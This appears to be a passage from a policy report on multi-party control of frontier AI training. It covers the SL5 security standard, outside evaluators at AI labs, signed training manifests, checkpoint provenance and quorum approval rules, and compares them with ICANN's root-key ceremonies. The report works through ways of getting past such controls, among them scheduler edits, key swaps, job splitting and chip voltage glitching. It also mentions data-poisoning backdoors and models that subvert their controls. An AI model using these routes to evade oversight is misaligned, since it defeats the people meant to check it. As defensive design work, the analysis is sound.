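*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much stricter design. A non-profit task force published the draft in March. It describes how a lab could resist the world's most capable intelligence services, defined as attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the task force does not claim that they endorse all of it. The draft is version 0.1, and no lab has to follow it. It is intended to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

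The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. One control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. Each lab lists those actions itself, with an emphasis on those involving its most capable models or the keys that protect them. For operations on model weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, a person with the highest of five clearance levels. Custodians undergo the closest monitoring and a new background check every 13 months. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, which would stop an executive from going to the same compliant colleague every time.

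A lab can enforce the rule through split knowledge, which divides a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. It can also use an approval workflow, in which ordinary software blocks the action until two people approve it. Either method satisfies the draft. The difference may be small against an outside attacker, but an executive who controls the workflow's administrators could have them change the rule.

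The draft's most useful feature for a training gate is the weight enclave, an isolated network that holds the weights of the most capable models. Inside it, the AI chips run only signed code, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. They also reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the computer that hosts them. Engineers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, and must test and sign it beforehand. A lab that built all this would have much of the hardware it needs to enforce signed training jobs.

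Signed code is not enough, because the same training program can produce a very different model if someone changes the data or reward settings it reads. The draft requires labs to screen data from outside. Automated detectors quarantine anything suspicious, and people review all of it or a sample. But an executive's poisoned data could come from inside the lab. The draft also doesn't specify who should hold the key that signs code for the enclave. If one person holds it, the chips will run whatever that person signs.

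The draft's controls do not mention the chief executive, but they would still restrict one who lacked a custodian's clearance. That executive could not enter the most secure areas unescorted, or carry out an operation on the weights unless a custodian agreed. However, the lab decides which models need this protection, which actions need two people and who becomes a custodian. It can keep models it considers lower-risk outside the enclaves, in a part of the network where staff and AI systems can run experimental code without full human review. A chief executive could raise the threshold for protection or appoint a friendlier custodian without breaking the rules.

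The lab would also certify its own buildings. The draft borrows its physical security rules from US intelligence facilities, which need government accreditation, but it lets the lab's chief security officer or a site security manager certify the lab's buildings instead. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Self-certification provides very little assurance against a chief executive who can replace the security officer.

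### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

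METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British House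 of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

OpenAI has made narrower agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November:

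- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using checkpoints and monitoring records from that run.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
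- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

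The published terms give evaluators at both companies the right to inspect and report, but not a signing key or a veto over a training job. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike those regulators, METR has no legal power over the company it evaluates.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR is free to publish, which answers part of the criticism. The objection about revocation still seems right. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, which is a deterrent, but an executive about to do something worse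 might accept the embarrassment.

Evaluators could still make it harder to hide a disabled control. Apollo's access at OpenAI includes records of interventions in training, which somebody could compare with a list of signed approvals to look for unapproved changes. However, Apollo's current assessment concerns models that work against their developers, rather than developers who misuse their authority. The September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was broader. Evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and would examine training pipelines as well as finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another evaluator, acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

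### The distance from custody that binds leaders

The technical gap is fairly small. Labs already run software that requires a second person's approval before granting access to weights, and Google can block a job whose code lacks the required approvals. Extending such a system to job manifests and checkpoints would take work but would not require new cryptography.

The gap in authority is much larger. In the arrangements the four labs have made public, the approvers are employees or company leaders, and the company runs the systems that enforce their decisions. The outsiders can publish a warning, but they can't stop a job. No lab has publicly committed to giving a required key to someone the chief executive can't remove.

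An evaluator who already works inside a lab would be an obvious candidate for that key. But the key would restrain a chief executive only if the signature were still required after the evaluator's contract was cancelled. Any action that needs the signature would have to stay blocked until someone other than the chief executive had appointed a replacement.

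## A lab scheme worked through, from job launch to checkpoint

Giving an outsider a key only helps if the lab's machines cannot train without it. Researchers have proposed such machines since at least 2024, though mostly so that governments could restrain companies and one another. A lab that wants to restrain its own leaders can use much of the same design, but it must guard against a different opponent who owns the machines.

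### Proposals for a shared start switch

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe dividing control over a training run's "start switch" among several parties, which might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes, and AI chips would process a job only if every party had signed it. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that requires more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. They call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

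A shared switch stops a reckless party from going ahead alone, but Sastry and colleagues also worry that it lets any party with a veto block useful work, including work that would make AI safer. Signers also need to know what they are approving, and the details of a training run may be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim about a run is true without revealing the facts behind it.

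Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes the same mechanism in a proposed treaty on advanced chips and compares it to distributing a veto. There, the mechanism is meant to discourage smuggling, because a diverted chip would be useless without the other parties' approval. The proposal does not cover a chief executive who trains a disloyal model on the company's own chips.

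The most detailed designs come from a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes putting a small guarantee processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could block any work that breaks a set of rules. One possible rule is that certain training runs need run-specific signatures from named authorities.

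Somebody has to be able to update those rules, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how a device could check an update. The device stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and a required number of signatures, k. When an update arrives, it takes four steps:

1. Hash the update.
2. Ignore any signature from someone who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted.
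3. Check each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
4. Accept the update once k different people have validly signed it.

Petrie and Aarne add that an update can change the list of signers or the number, k, who must approve later updates. This is useful when a signer leaves. It also means that k signers who agree once could reduce k to one, and the device would then accept updates approved by a single signer.

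In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and gave shared control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility grades, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype. The open questions were how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer doesn't respond, who chooses the signers and how much delay the signatures would add.

That grade applies to a system that rival states could rely on. A lab's engineering problem is easier because the lab already runs the software that assigns jobs to its machines, so it can put a gate there without waiting for new chips. The drawback is that the lab's own administrators would maintain the gate.

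### From manifest to launch

Suppose a lab wants to run a large reinforcement learning job on its newest model. A program writes the job manifest, which identifies the code, the data and the starting checkpoint by their hashes. The key holders then sign the hash of the manifest. Changing a reward setting after that would invalidate the signatures.

The manifest protects only what it lists. If the code downloads a file while it runs, whoever controls that file can alter the training without changing the manifest. The job therefore has to run in a sealed environment, where it can access only what the manifest lists.

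*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working platform of this kind. Users submit data, a model and settings, but they can't run their own code or open a command line on the training machines. The platform runs an approved training program, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record of them. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But these were tiny jobs on one consumer graphics card, and the platform supports only a few standard kinds of task. Researchers at a leading lab write new training code all the time, so the limits a sealed environment put on their work would be a bigger drawback than the extra computing time.

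Reinforcement learning makes the manifest harder to write because the model produces much of its training data during the run, and that data can't be hashed in advance. The manifest can instead fix the tasks, the code that scores the answers and, if another model does the scoring, that model's checkpoint.

The key holders then review the job. People can't read a hash, so each holder needs to see what has changed since the last approved job, on a device that the lab's administrators don't control. Without such a device, holders may approve something they can't read, as Bybit's signers did. Outside holders also need access to trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative could inspect sensitive records in a controlled setting and take away only what they can remember. This would be more useful than a redacted report to someone deciding whether to sign.

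Once enough holders have signed the manifest, the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, checks their signatures against its stored public keys. It should also reject any manifest that has expired or already been used. Otherwise an executive could rerun a job approved before the lab fixed a faulty data filter.

An executive's easiest way past the scheduler is through somebody with administrator rights. That person could edit the scheduler to skip the check, start the job by hand, or replace the stored public keys with keys that the executive controls. If the keys were replaced, the check would appear to work normally, and its log would show a full set of valid signatures.

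A second check on the accelerators, the chips that do the training, would make this harder. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that rollback protection makes them refuse older versions. If the firmware checked the manifest, the lab's administrators couldn't simply remove the check. The lab would need the manufacturer's help to build this, and would have to trust the manufacturer afterwards. An attacker with physical access to some chips can still get them to accept unsigned firmware by disturbing their voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, but doing that to the thousands of chips in a large run would be hard to hide.

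The accelerators also need a copy of the public keys. Ansari describes a design that builds them permanently into the chip, so no executive could swap them. But the lab would then have to replace the chips if someone broke the signature algorithm. It is probably better to keep the keys replaceable and apply the lab's strictest approval rule to replacing them.

The simplest bypass is to use machines that never check signatures. An executive could rent chips under another project's budget, or keep an old cluster out of the scheme. Petrie and Aarne make the related point that software checks can produce convincing records of what ran but can't stop a developer from running other software. Cloud bills and power use would reveal some of this, because providers already record how many chip-hours each customer uses. An outside key holder should therefore be able to compare the lab's spending on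 computing with its list of gated machines.

### Checkpoints and their ancestry

The lab has another chance to catch a model trained on ungated machines before anyone uses it. The lab can require every checkpoint to have a signed record of where it came from.

A checkpoint usually consists of many files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an AI security industry coalition, recommends one signed list containing the hash of every file. For extremely large models, it suggests hashing portions of files separately so that many machines can share the work. At one gigabyte a second, a single machine would take more than half an hour to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint, while a hundred machines in parallel would take about 20 seconds.

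CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. It advises users to check the signature as late as possible, ideally just before they load the model into memory. An executive could swap one set of weights for another between the signing and the check.

People can't sign every checkpoint of a long run, so a machine would do it, using a key kept in an HSM. Each record would contain the hash of the checkpoint's file list, the hash of the manifest that authorised the job, and the hash of the parent checkpoint's record. If someone replaces a checkpoint in the middle of the chain, its hash no longer matches the one in its record. If they replace that record too, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. CoSAI calls this linking "signature chaining". Vandendriessche and colleagues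 leave it to future work, so each of their records covers a single training job.

An administrator who controls the signing machine could still give it swapped weights and get a genuine signature. Ansari describes a research method that could help, called proof-of-learning. The lab saves snapshots of the weights and records which data it used between them. An auditor then reruns the training between two snapshots and compares the result with the second.

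With this method, an executive would have to disguise the swap as the result of ordinary training in some segment, and the auditor would have to find that segment. An auditor who repeats 20 randomly chosen segments out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including it, so it would make sense to start with segments where the weights changed unusually. Ansari thinks these methods still need research before anyone can rely on them.

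Release needs a fresh quorum because the holders approved the launch before the model existed, and they now have test results to consider. The gate also checks the records for all of the model's ancestors, back to the first, and blocks release if any ancestor lacks a valid record. Release should include internal use as well as sale to customers, since a disloyal model that writes the lab's code could do a lot of damage without being used outside the lab.

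The servers that run the model make the final check. An executive could avoid it by answering users' requests from a server outside the scheme, and users couldn't tell. Signatures give more protection when customers download the model themselves. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, so customers can detect tampering that happens after signing. NVIDIA's own leaders could still avoid detection by having the altered model signed.

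### Why the lab needs tiers

Suppose a lab starts 3,000 jobs a day, each job needs five signatures, and a key holder spends ten minutes on each review. That comes to 15,000 reviews, or 2,500 hours of work, a day. Nine key holders would each have to work about 278 hours a day, so in practice they would sign without reviewing the jobs.

The lab therefore has to save human attention for the jobs that matter most. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for updates to their guarantee processor, where a change to the whole system might need a supermajority and a change to a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. A lab could divide its approvals like this:

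| What needs approval | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Small experiments that can't lead to a release | A machine, following a policy that the quorum has signed |
| Restarts, and changes within a range that the manifest already allows | A machine, with notice to the key holders |
| Large runs, any training of a model meant for release, and the release itself | The full quorum |
| The machine's policy, the approval rule and the list of public keys | A stricter quorum, after a delay |

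The policy lists the programs, data sources and starting checkpoints that the signing machine may approve, and limits how much compute a job may use. People review the policy once and the machine applies it thousands of times, so a careless error in it does more harm than carelessly signing one job.

An executive could try to split a large job into many small ones. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer doing the same by presenting parts of one large run as several unrelated runs. They propose attaching a running count of computation to data as it moves between chips, with a separate entry for each source to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single total could reach 5,000 because it counts the first chip's work twice, although the chips have done only 3,000 operations.

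Counting computation doesn't catch a small job that does a lot of harm. The 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment would fit easily into a small job. It matters more to limit where a job's results can go. The machine can attach an "experimental" label to every checkpoint it approves, and the release gate can block any model with an experimental checkpoint in its ancestry. Ancestry has to include any model that wrote training data or scored answers, as well as earlier versions of the weights. Otherwise an executive could create a loyal model as a small experiment and use its output to train the model the lab releases.

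### Choosing an approval rule

Suppose three directors, four members of the lab's safety staff and two outsiders each hold a key. One possible rule requires signatures from at least two directors, two safety staff and one outsider. Another requires signatures from any five of the nine holders. All 126 possible groups of five satisfy the second rule, but only 36 of them satisfy the first.

Assume that each holder has a 0.2 probability of giving in to pressure to approve a bad job, independently of the others. This number is invented for the example, since nobody has measured it. For the mixed rule, an executive needs all three of these to happen:

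- At least two of the three directors give in: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.
- At least two of the four safety staff give in: 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.181.
- At least one of the two outsiders gives in: 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Multiplying them gives 0.0068, so the executive captures the quorum about 0.7% of the time. Under the flat rule, the probability that exactly five holders give in is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or 0.0165. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to 0.0196, or 2.0%.

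Both results assume that the holders act independently, but executives can often influence many people at once. A chief executive who doesn't hold a key might control the safety staff's careers and have the directors' confidence. If this executive can get all seven insiders to give in, the flat rule always fails, because it requires only five holders. The mixed rule fails only if an outsider also gives in, which happens 36% of the time.

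Requiring both outsiders to sign would reduce this to 0.2², or 4%, but would also make the gate less reliable. Assume that each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, again independently. The probability of reaching enough people is 0.9928 for the directors, 0.9995 for the safety staff and 0.9975 for at least one outsider. Their product is 0.990, so the lab can't form a quorum about 1.0% of the time. If both outsiders must sign, the probability of reaching them falls to 0.95², or 0.9025, and the lab can't form a quorum 10.4% of the time.

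Adding outsiders gives the lab better choices. In the table below, every rule except the flat one also requires two of the three directors and two of the four safety staff.

| Approval rule | Capture if all seven insiders give in | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9 | 100% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 of 2 outsiders | 36% | 1.0% |
| 2 of 2 outsiders | 4% | 10.4% |
| 2 of 3 outsiders | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 of 4 outsiders | 2.7% | 2.2% |

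On these assumptions, requiring three of four outsiders is safer and more reliable than requiring two of two. But two more people see the lab's secrets, and the outsiders have to be independent. If all four work for one organisation and give in together, the chance of enough of them giving in rises from 2.7% to 20%. Four outsiders from four organisations would be much better, if the lab could persuade them all to serve.

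The calculations also treat each request as a single attempt, but an executive who is refused could rename the job and ask again. If the holders' responses were independent each time, ten attempts against the original mixed rule would raise the chance of capture from 0.7% to 6.6%. In practice, holders are more likely to refuse a request they have already refused, if they recognise it. The gate should therefore show every holder any earlier request with similar data or settings, and who refused it.

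### Silence and emergency stops

When a key holder doesn't answer a launch request, the safe default is not to start the job. The request should also expire, perhaps after three days. Otherwise, an executive could collect a signature from one holder in March and another in June, each given for reasons that no longer apply.

A job already running is harder to control. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner of a chip decides what information reaches it, so the owner can block any stop command. The only reliable way to stop a job is to give it a permission that expires. A lab could let each large job run for one week, after which the machines save a checkpoint and pause unless key holders renew the permission.

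*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last part of the flexHEG study, applies this idea to agreements between states. A set of rules might expire after three months. All the approvers must sign new rules, but a smaller number can extend the old ones, so a single state can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

A lab has to choose its renewal quorum just as carefully. If all nine holders had to renew, any of them could stop a job by refusing, but if each were independently absent 5% of the time, the lab would miss 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of its renewals. If any three holders could renew, the lab would almost never miss a renewal, but an executive who controlled the insiders could block a stop message and keep renewing the job indefinitely.

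A reasonable compromise is to require one outsider and any two other holders. Both outsiders would be unavailable in 0.25% of weeks, so a 20-week run would have about a 5% chance of at least one unplanned pause. A holder who wanted to stop a job would send the stop message and tell both outsiders. If the executive blocked the message, the job could run until the end of the week but would need an outsider's agreement to continue after that. A shorter period would limit the damage further but require more frequent signatures.

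The scheme should let one person stop a job but require the full launch quorum to start or resume one. A mistaken start could produce a model that harms people or hides what it is doing, which is worse than the expensive machine time wasted by a mistaken stop. Under the original mixed rule, no single holder can keep a job stopped, because the other eight can still form a quorum. If both outsiders must sign, either can block a restart indefinitely, which is the veto power that worried Sastry and colleagues.

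An executive with one friendly key holder could also misuse the stop button to halt retraining meant to remove a backdoor. The button should therefore pause only training jobs, leave data filters and monitoring running, and record who pressed it.

In some emergencies, such as when a released model begins to do something dangerous, the lab may need to act quickly. It can usually do so without an override by letting one person restore the previous release, which a quorum has already approved. The key holders would need to be able to withdraw that option for any release they later found unsafe.

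### Changing the rule itself

An approval rule gives no more protection than the procedure for changing it. Suppose the lab requires the mixed quorum for launches but lets any five of the nine holders amend the rule. An executive who controls the seven insiders could have them vote to remove the outsiders from the rule and then approve the job without an outsider's signature. The chance of capture would rise from 36% to 100%.

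Amendments therefore need a quorum at least as strict as the one they could weaken. A lab with two outsiders could let either of them approve a launch but require both to approve an amendment. The 10.4% lockout matters less for amendments, because a rule change can normally wait until an absent holder returns. Amendments should also wait a few weeks, and every holder should get the same notice as when the lab replaces a holder.

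If one of the two outsiders dies or loses their key, the lab can't change the rule, even to appoint a successor, because any change requires both of them. To prevent this, the lab can register a reserve holder for each outsider when it sets up the scheme. Any other replacement should count as an amendment, since whoever chooses the holders can eventually control the quorum, as the pressure on OpenAI's board illustrates.

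Tightening the rule should need the full amendment quorum, just as loosening it does. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet under which rules can only become more permissive, so that chip owners needn't fear new restrictions. They consider it more feasible than other limits on future rules, which are hard to define precisely. A lab would want the opposite, a ratchet that only tightens, but it would have trouble defining "tighter". For example, raising the quorum to nine of nine looks stricter, but the lab would then fail to form a quorum 37% of the time. After a few missed launches, an executive would have a convincing argument for an override.

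Aarne and Petrie also describe how signers could approve two versions of the rules. They might publicly sign a strict new version while secretly extending the old one for use in their own data centres, where the chips could not detect that the new version existed. Similarly, if a quorum gave in to an executive just once, the executive could get it to sign a weaker rule and save the file for later. One defence is to keep each holder's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, and to have the gate reject any rule numbered lower than the one it already uses. The saved file would still work until the holders approved another amendment, so the gate should also require every amendment to appear in a log that all the holders can read before it takes effect.

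## The internet's root key and its staff-only fallback

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has shared control of the root key with outsiders since 2010. The outsiders control access to the cards that activate the key, and anyone can watch ICANN use it. But when the pandemic kept the outsiders at home in 2020, ICANN's staff used the key without them in the room, which the design had always allowed.

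### What the root key signs

When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The resolver starts from the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .nl, and works down from there. A forged answer at any level could send the person to an impostor's website. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, lets the resolver check a digital signature at each level.

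Two keys protect the root zone. Verisign, the US company that maintains the zone, signs its contents with a working key that it changes regularly. ICANN's affiliate PTI, operating as IANA, looks after the root key, formally called the key signing key or KSK. The root key signs only the short list of current keys, which includes Verisign's. Resolvers around the world store the public half of the root key and use it to check Verisign's key. They then use Verisign's key to check the zone, the zone to check .com, and so on.

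IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature from the root key to 21 days of validity. If ICANN stopped making signatures, resolvers that check them would soon reject even correct answers, and their users would lose access to much of the internet. ICANN therefore has to guard against losing access to the key as well as against theft.

### A signing ceremony step by step

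A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important key. ICANN usually holds four a year, alternating between El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. Each site keeps HSMs containing the root key in one safe. A second safe contains deposit boxes, and each box holds the smart card of one crypto officer, an outside volunteer who represents the technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describe the main steps:

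1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it will use in the next quarter.
2. On the day, the ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room with two controllers, each of whom knows the combination of one safe.
3. At least three crypto officers open their deposit boxes. Each box needs two keys, the officer's and the administrator's.
4. The participants take an HSM to the ceremony room and insert three officers' cards, one at a time.
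5. The signing computer checks that Verisign's file follows from the previous one, or a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the file's hash.
6. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter.
7. The participants switch off the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in numbered tamper-evident bags, and return them to the safes.

IANA's procedure requires at least nine people, three of them crypto officers and six in internal roles. An outside auditor also observes, and ICANN streams the event online. It typically takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Using a hardware security module (HSM) is not difficult, but APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) explains that participants follow so many steps because a mistake would undermine trust in the signatures.

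### Cards and recovery shares

The October 2025 policy requires 3 of 7 crypto officers to activate an HSM. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, so there are 14 in total. IANA (2020) listed reducing the risk of collusion as one aim of this design, since staff need outsiders to complete a ceremony.

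The cards' PIN adds no protection because the published policy sets it to 11223344 on every card. Anyone with three cards and an HSM can therefore activate the key.

Another seven outsiders hold recovery shares. ICANN keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites, and any five of these outsiders can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. Staff would need their help if, for example, both of a site's HSMs failed and the root key had to be restored from a backup. The recovery holders can't sign anything by themselves because the backups are in ICANN's safes. Each holder keeps their share in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that they still have it.

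A recovery holder therefore actually possesses a share, while a crypto officer takes home only the metal key to a box in ICANN's safe, where the card stays. This difference became important in 2020.

### A jammed safe in February 2020

ICANN had scheduled its 40th ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, while workers were replacing ageing locks, one of the safes would not open. Kim Davies, the president of PTI, explains in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020) that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move.

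A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the lock, whose anti-tampering defences slowed the work. One of the crypto officers described the wait in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Officers normally travel for a two-day window, but three, exactly the number needed, could stay longer. They held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday 15 February.

If one of the three had gone home, ICANN could have tried again later or moved to the duplicate site in Virginia, as IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) noted. The previous ceremony had produced enough signatures to last until the end of March.

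The delay did not weaken the quorum, because three officers still brought their keys, but it showed that even a good safe gives limited protection against its owner. ICANN's staff had to wait two days and left obvious damage, but they could still get in by drilling. Drilling is the manufacturer's recommended remedy for a failed lock, and the tools and instructions are readily available.

### The staff-only ceremony

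The next ceremony was due on 23 April in Culpeper. By late March, travel restrictions made it doubtful that enough officers could get there. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record four options, in order of preference:

| Option | What would happen | Who could move on to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | A normal ceremony, with at least three crypto officers | The head of IANA services |
| B | A ceremony on a new date, with the three Culpeper officers who lived in the US | ICANN's president |
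| C | A ceremony in El Segundo with Los Angeles staff and no officers present | ICANN's board |
| D | ICANN stops signing the root zone | Nobody, as this was the last resort |

Option D would have required persuading resolver operators worldwide to turn off their DNSSEC checks at short notice. ICANN expected widespread outages in that case, so in practice the choice was between finding three officers and proceeding without them.

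The staff still needed three cards. Davies told a mailing list for DNS operators that the officers could send their metal keys to Los Angeles, or ICANN could drill open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) answered that ICANN might not have a choice, and asked what would make the plan more acceptable.

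Myasoedov replied that staff could already carry out any operation without the officers, so the officers' presence was the only real source of confidence. Davies disagreed, pointing to the outside audits, the video footage, and the software and logs that ICANN publishes after each ceremony. Lansing (2020), in the same discussion, thought the problem was mainly perception, because drilling a safe brings certain images to mind.

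Warren Kumari asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after the cameras were off. Staff could put numbered seals over the locks, but the people signing the seals would also have the keys. Kisteleki (2020) trusted the staff but agreed that no one could prove this. He and Kumari seem right, because even if a recording shows that one ceremony followed its script, it can't rule out a second, unrecorded one.

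ICANN chose option C and avoided the drill. Four officers wrapped their metal keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent each one to a different staff member, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*. Only three keys were needed, so one was a spare. The bags were to stay sealed until the ceremony so that each officer could see that nobody had touched their key.

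Formal approval came late in the process. An internal ICANN committee changed the rules on 6 April to permit the plan. In a 14 April message forwarded by Sarras (*Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020), Davies said that staff were already working with the four officers to move their credentials. The board approved the plan on 16 April.

On 23 April, seven people held the ceremony in El Segundo. The officers watched by livestream and could raise concerns in a private chat, and the auditor also watched remotely. The staff signed nine months of material instead of the usual three so they wouldn't need another ceremony that year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) still provides the script, the footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the computer's operating system.

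ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), ICANN's cryptographic key manager, announced that the last batch went out on 16 November. Storing the signatures created a risk that, if someone stole one of the Verisign keys they covered, they would continue to authenticate it during their validity periods. IANA's rules normally forbid any signature that expires more than 180 days ahead. The current policy allows an exception in a disaster if ICANN's side and Verisign both consent and their executives approve, but it doesn't require the crypto officers to agree.

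In February 2021, seven local staff signed another nine months of material under a similar emergency plan, which Pavez had announced in December. Together, the two ceremonies supplied every root key signature the internet needed from July 2020 to the end of 2021.

### What the outsiders could prevent

The four officers sent their keys voluntarily in 2020, so ICANN did not override anyone. But if they had refused, the ceremony would probably still have gone ahead. In *The Best Laid Plans…*, Damas (2020), one of the officers, expected staff to force open the boxes, possibly with a locksmith. Damas described the officers' role as providing accountability on the internet's behalf.

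The written rules support that description. According to ICANN's minutes, the sites were "expressly designed" to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. Under the 2022 procedure, if an officer's key is unavailable, the first step is to force the box open. The procedure calls for one officer to attend, but the box can be forced open without one. The 2025 policy still requires emergency procedures for a ceremony with too few outsiders.

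A secret signing would take at least four insiders. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness could enter the safe room together, and the two controllers could open the safes. The four could then force open three deposit boxes and type in the published PIN. They would probably also want help from a system administrator, who has the codes for the alarm and the door locks. One executive could not do this alone, but ICANN's side appoints the people in these roles, and PTI's president can choose who administers a ceremony.

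These conspirators would find it hard to hide what they had done. They would have to repair three locks and replace sealed bags whose serial numbers appear in earlier records, and the officers could notice the changes at the next ceremony. To use the signature, the conspirators would also have to send it to someone's resolver, and anyone who kept a copy could show that it matched no published ceremony. The outsiders can't prevent misuse, but they and the public records make it likely that someone would discover it.

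The deterrent depends partly on how often someone checks for tampering. Because the sites alternate, each normally goes about six months between ceremonies. But the records in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* indicate that Culpeper had none from November 2019 to October 2021, a gap of 23 months. Alarms and cameras still protected the site during that time, but no crypto officer opened a box there for a signing and checked that the card was in its original bag.

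Audits don't fill this gap completely. IANA (2026) reports that the root key has passed sixteen consecutive annual audits without an exception, over a period that includes both staff-only ceremonies. Such an audit tests whether an organisation followed its stated controls, and ICANN had revised its controls before the first staff-only ceremony. An AI lab could pass the same kind of audit after its chief executive had properly amended the rules to remove the outsiders.

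### The key change of October 2026

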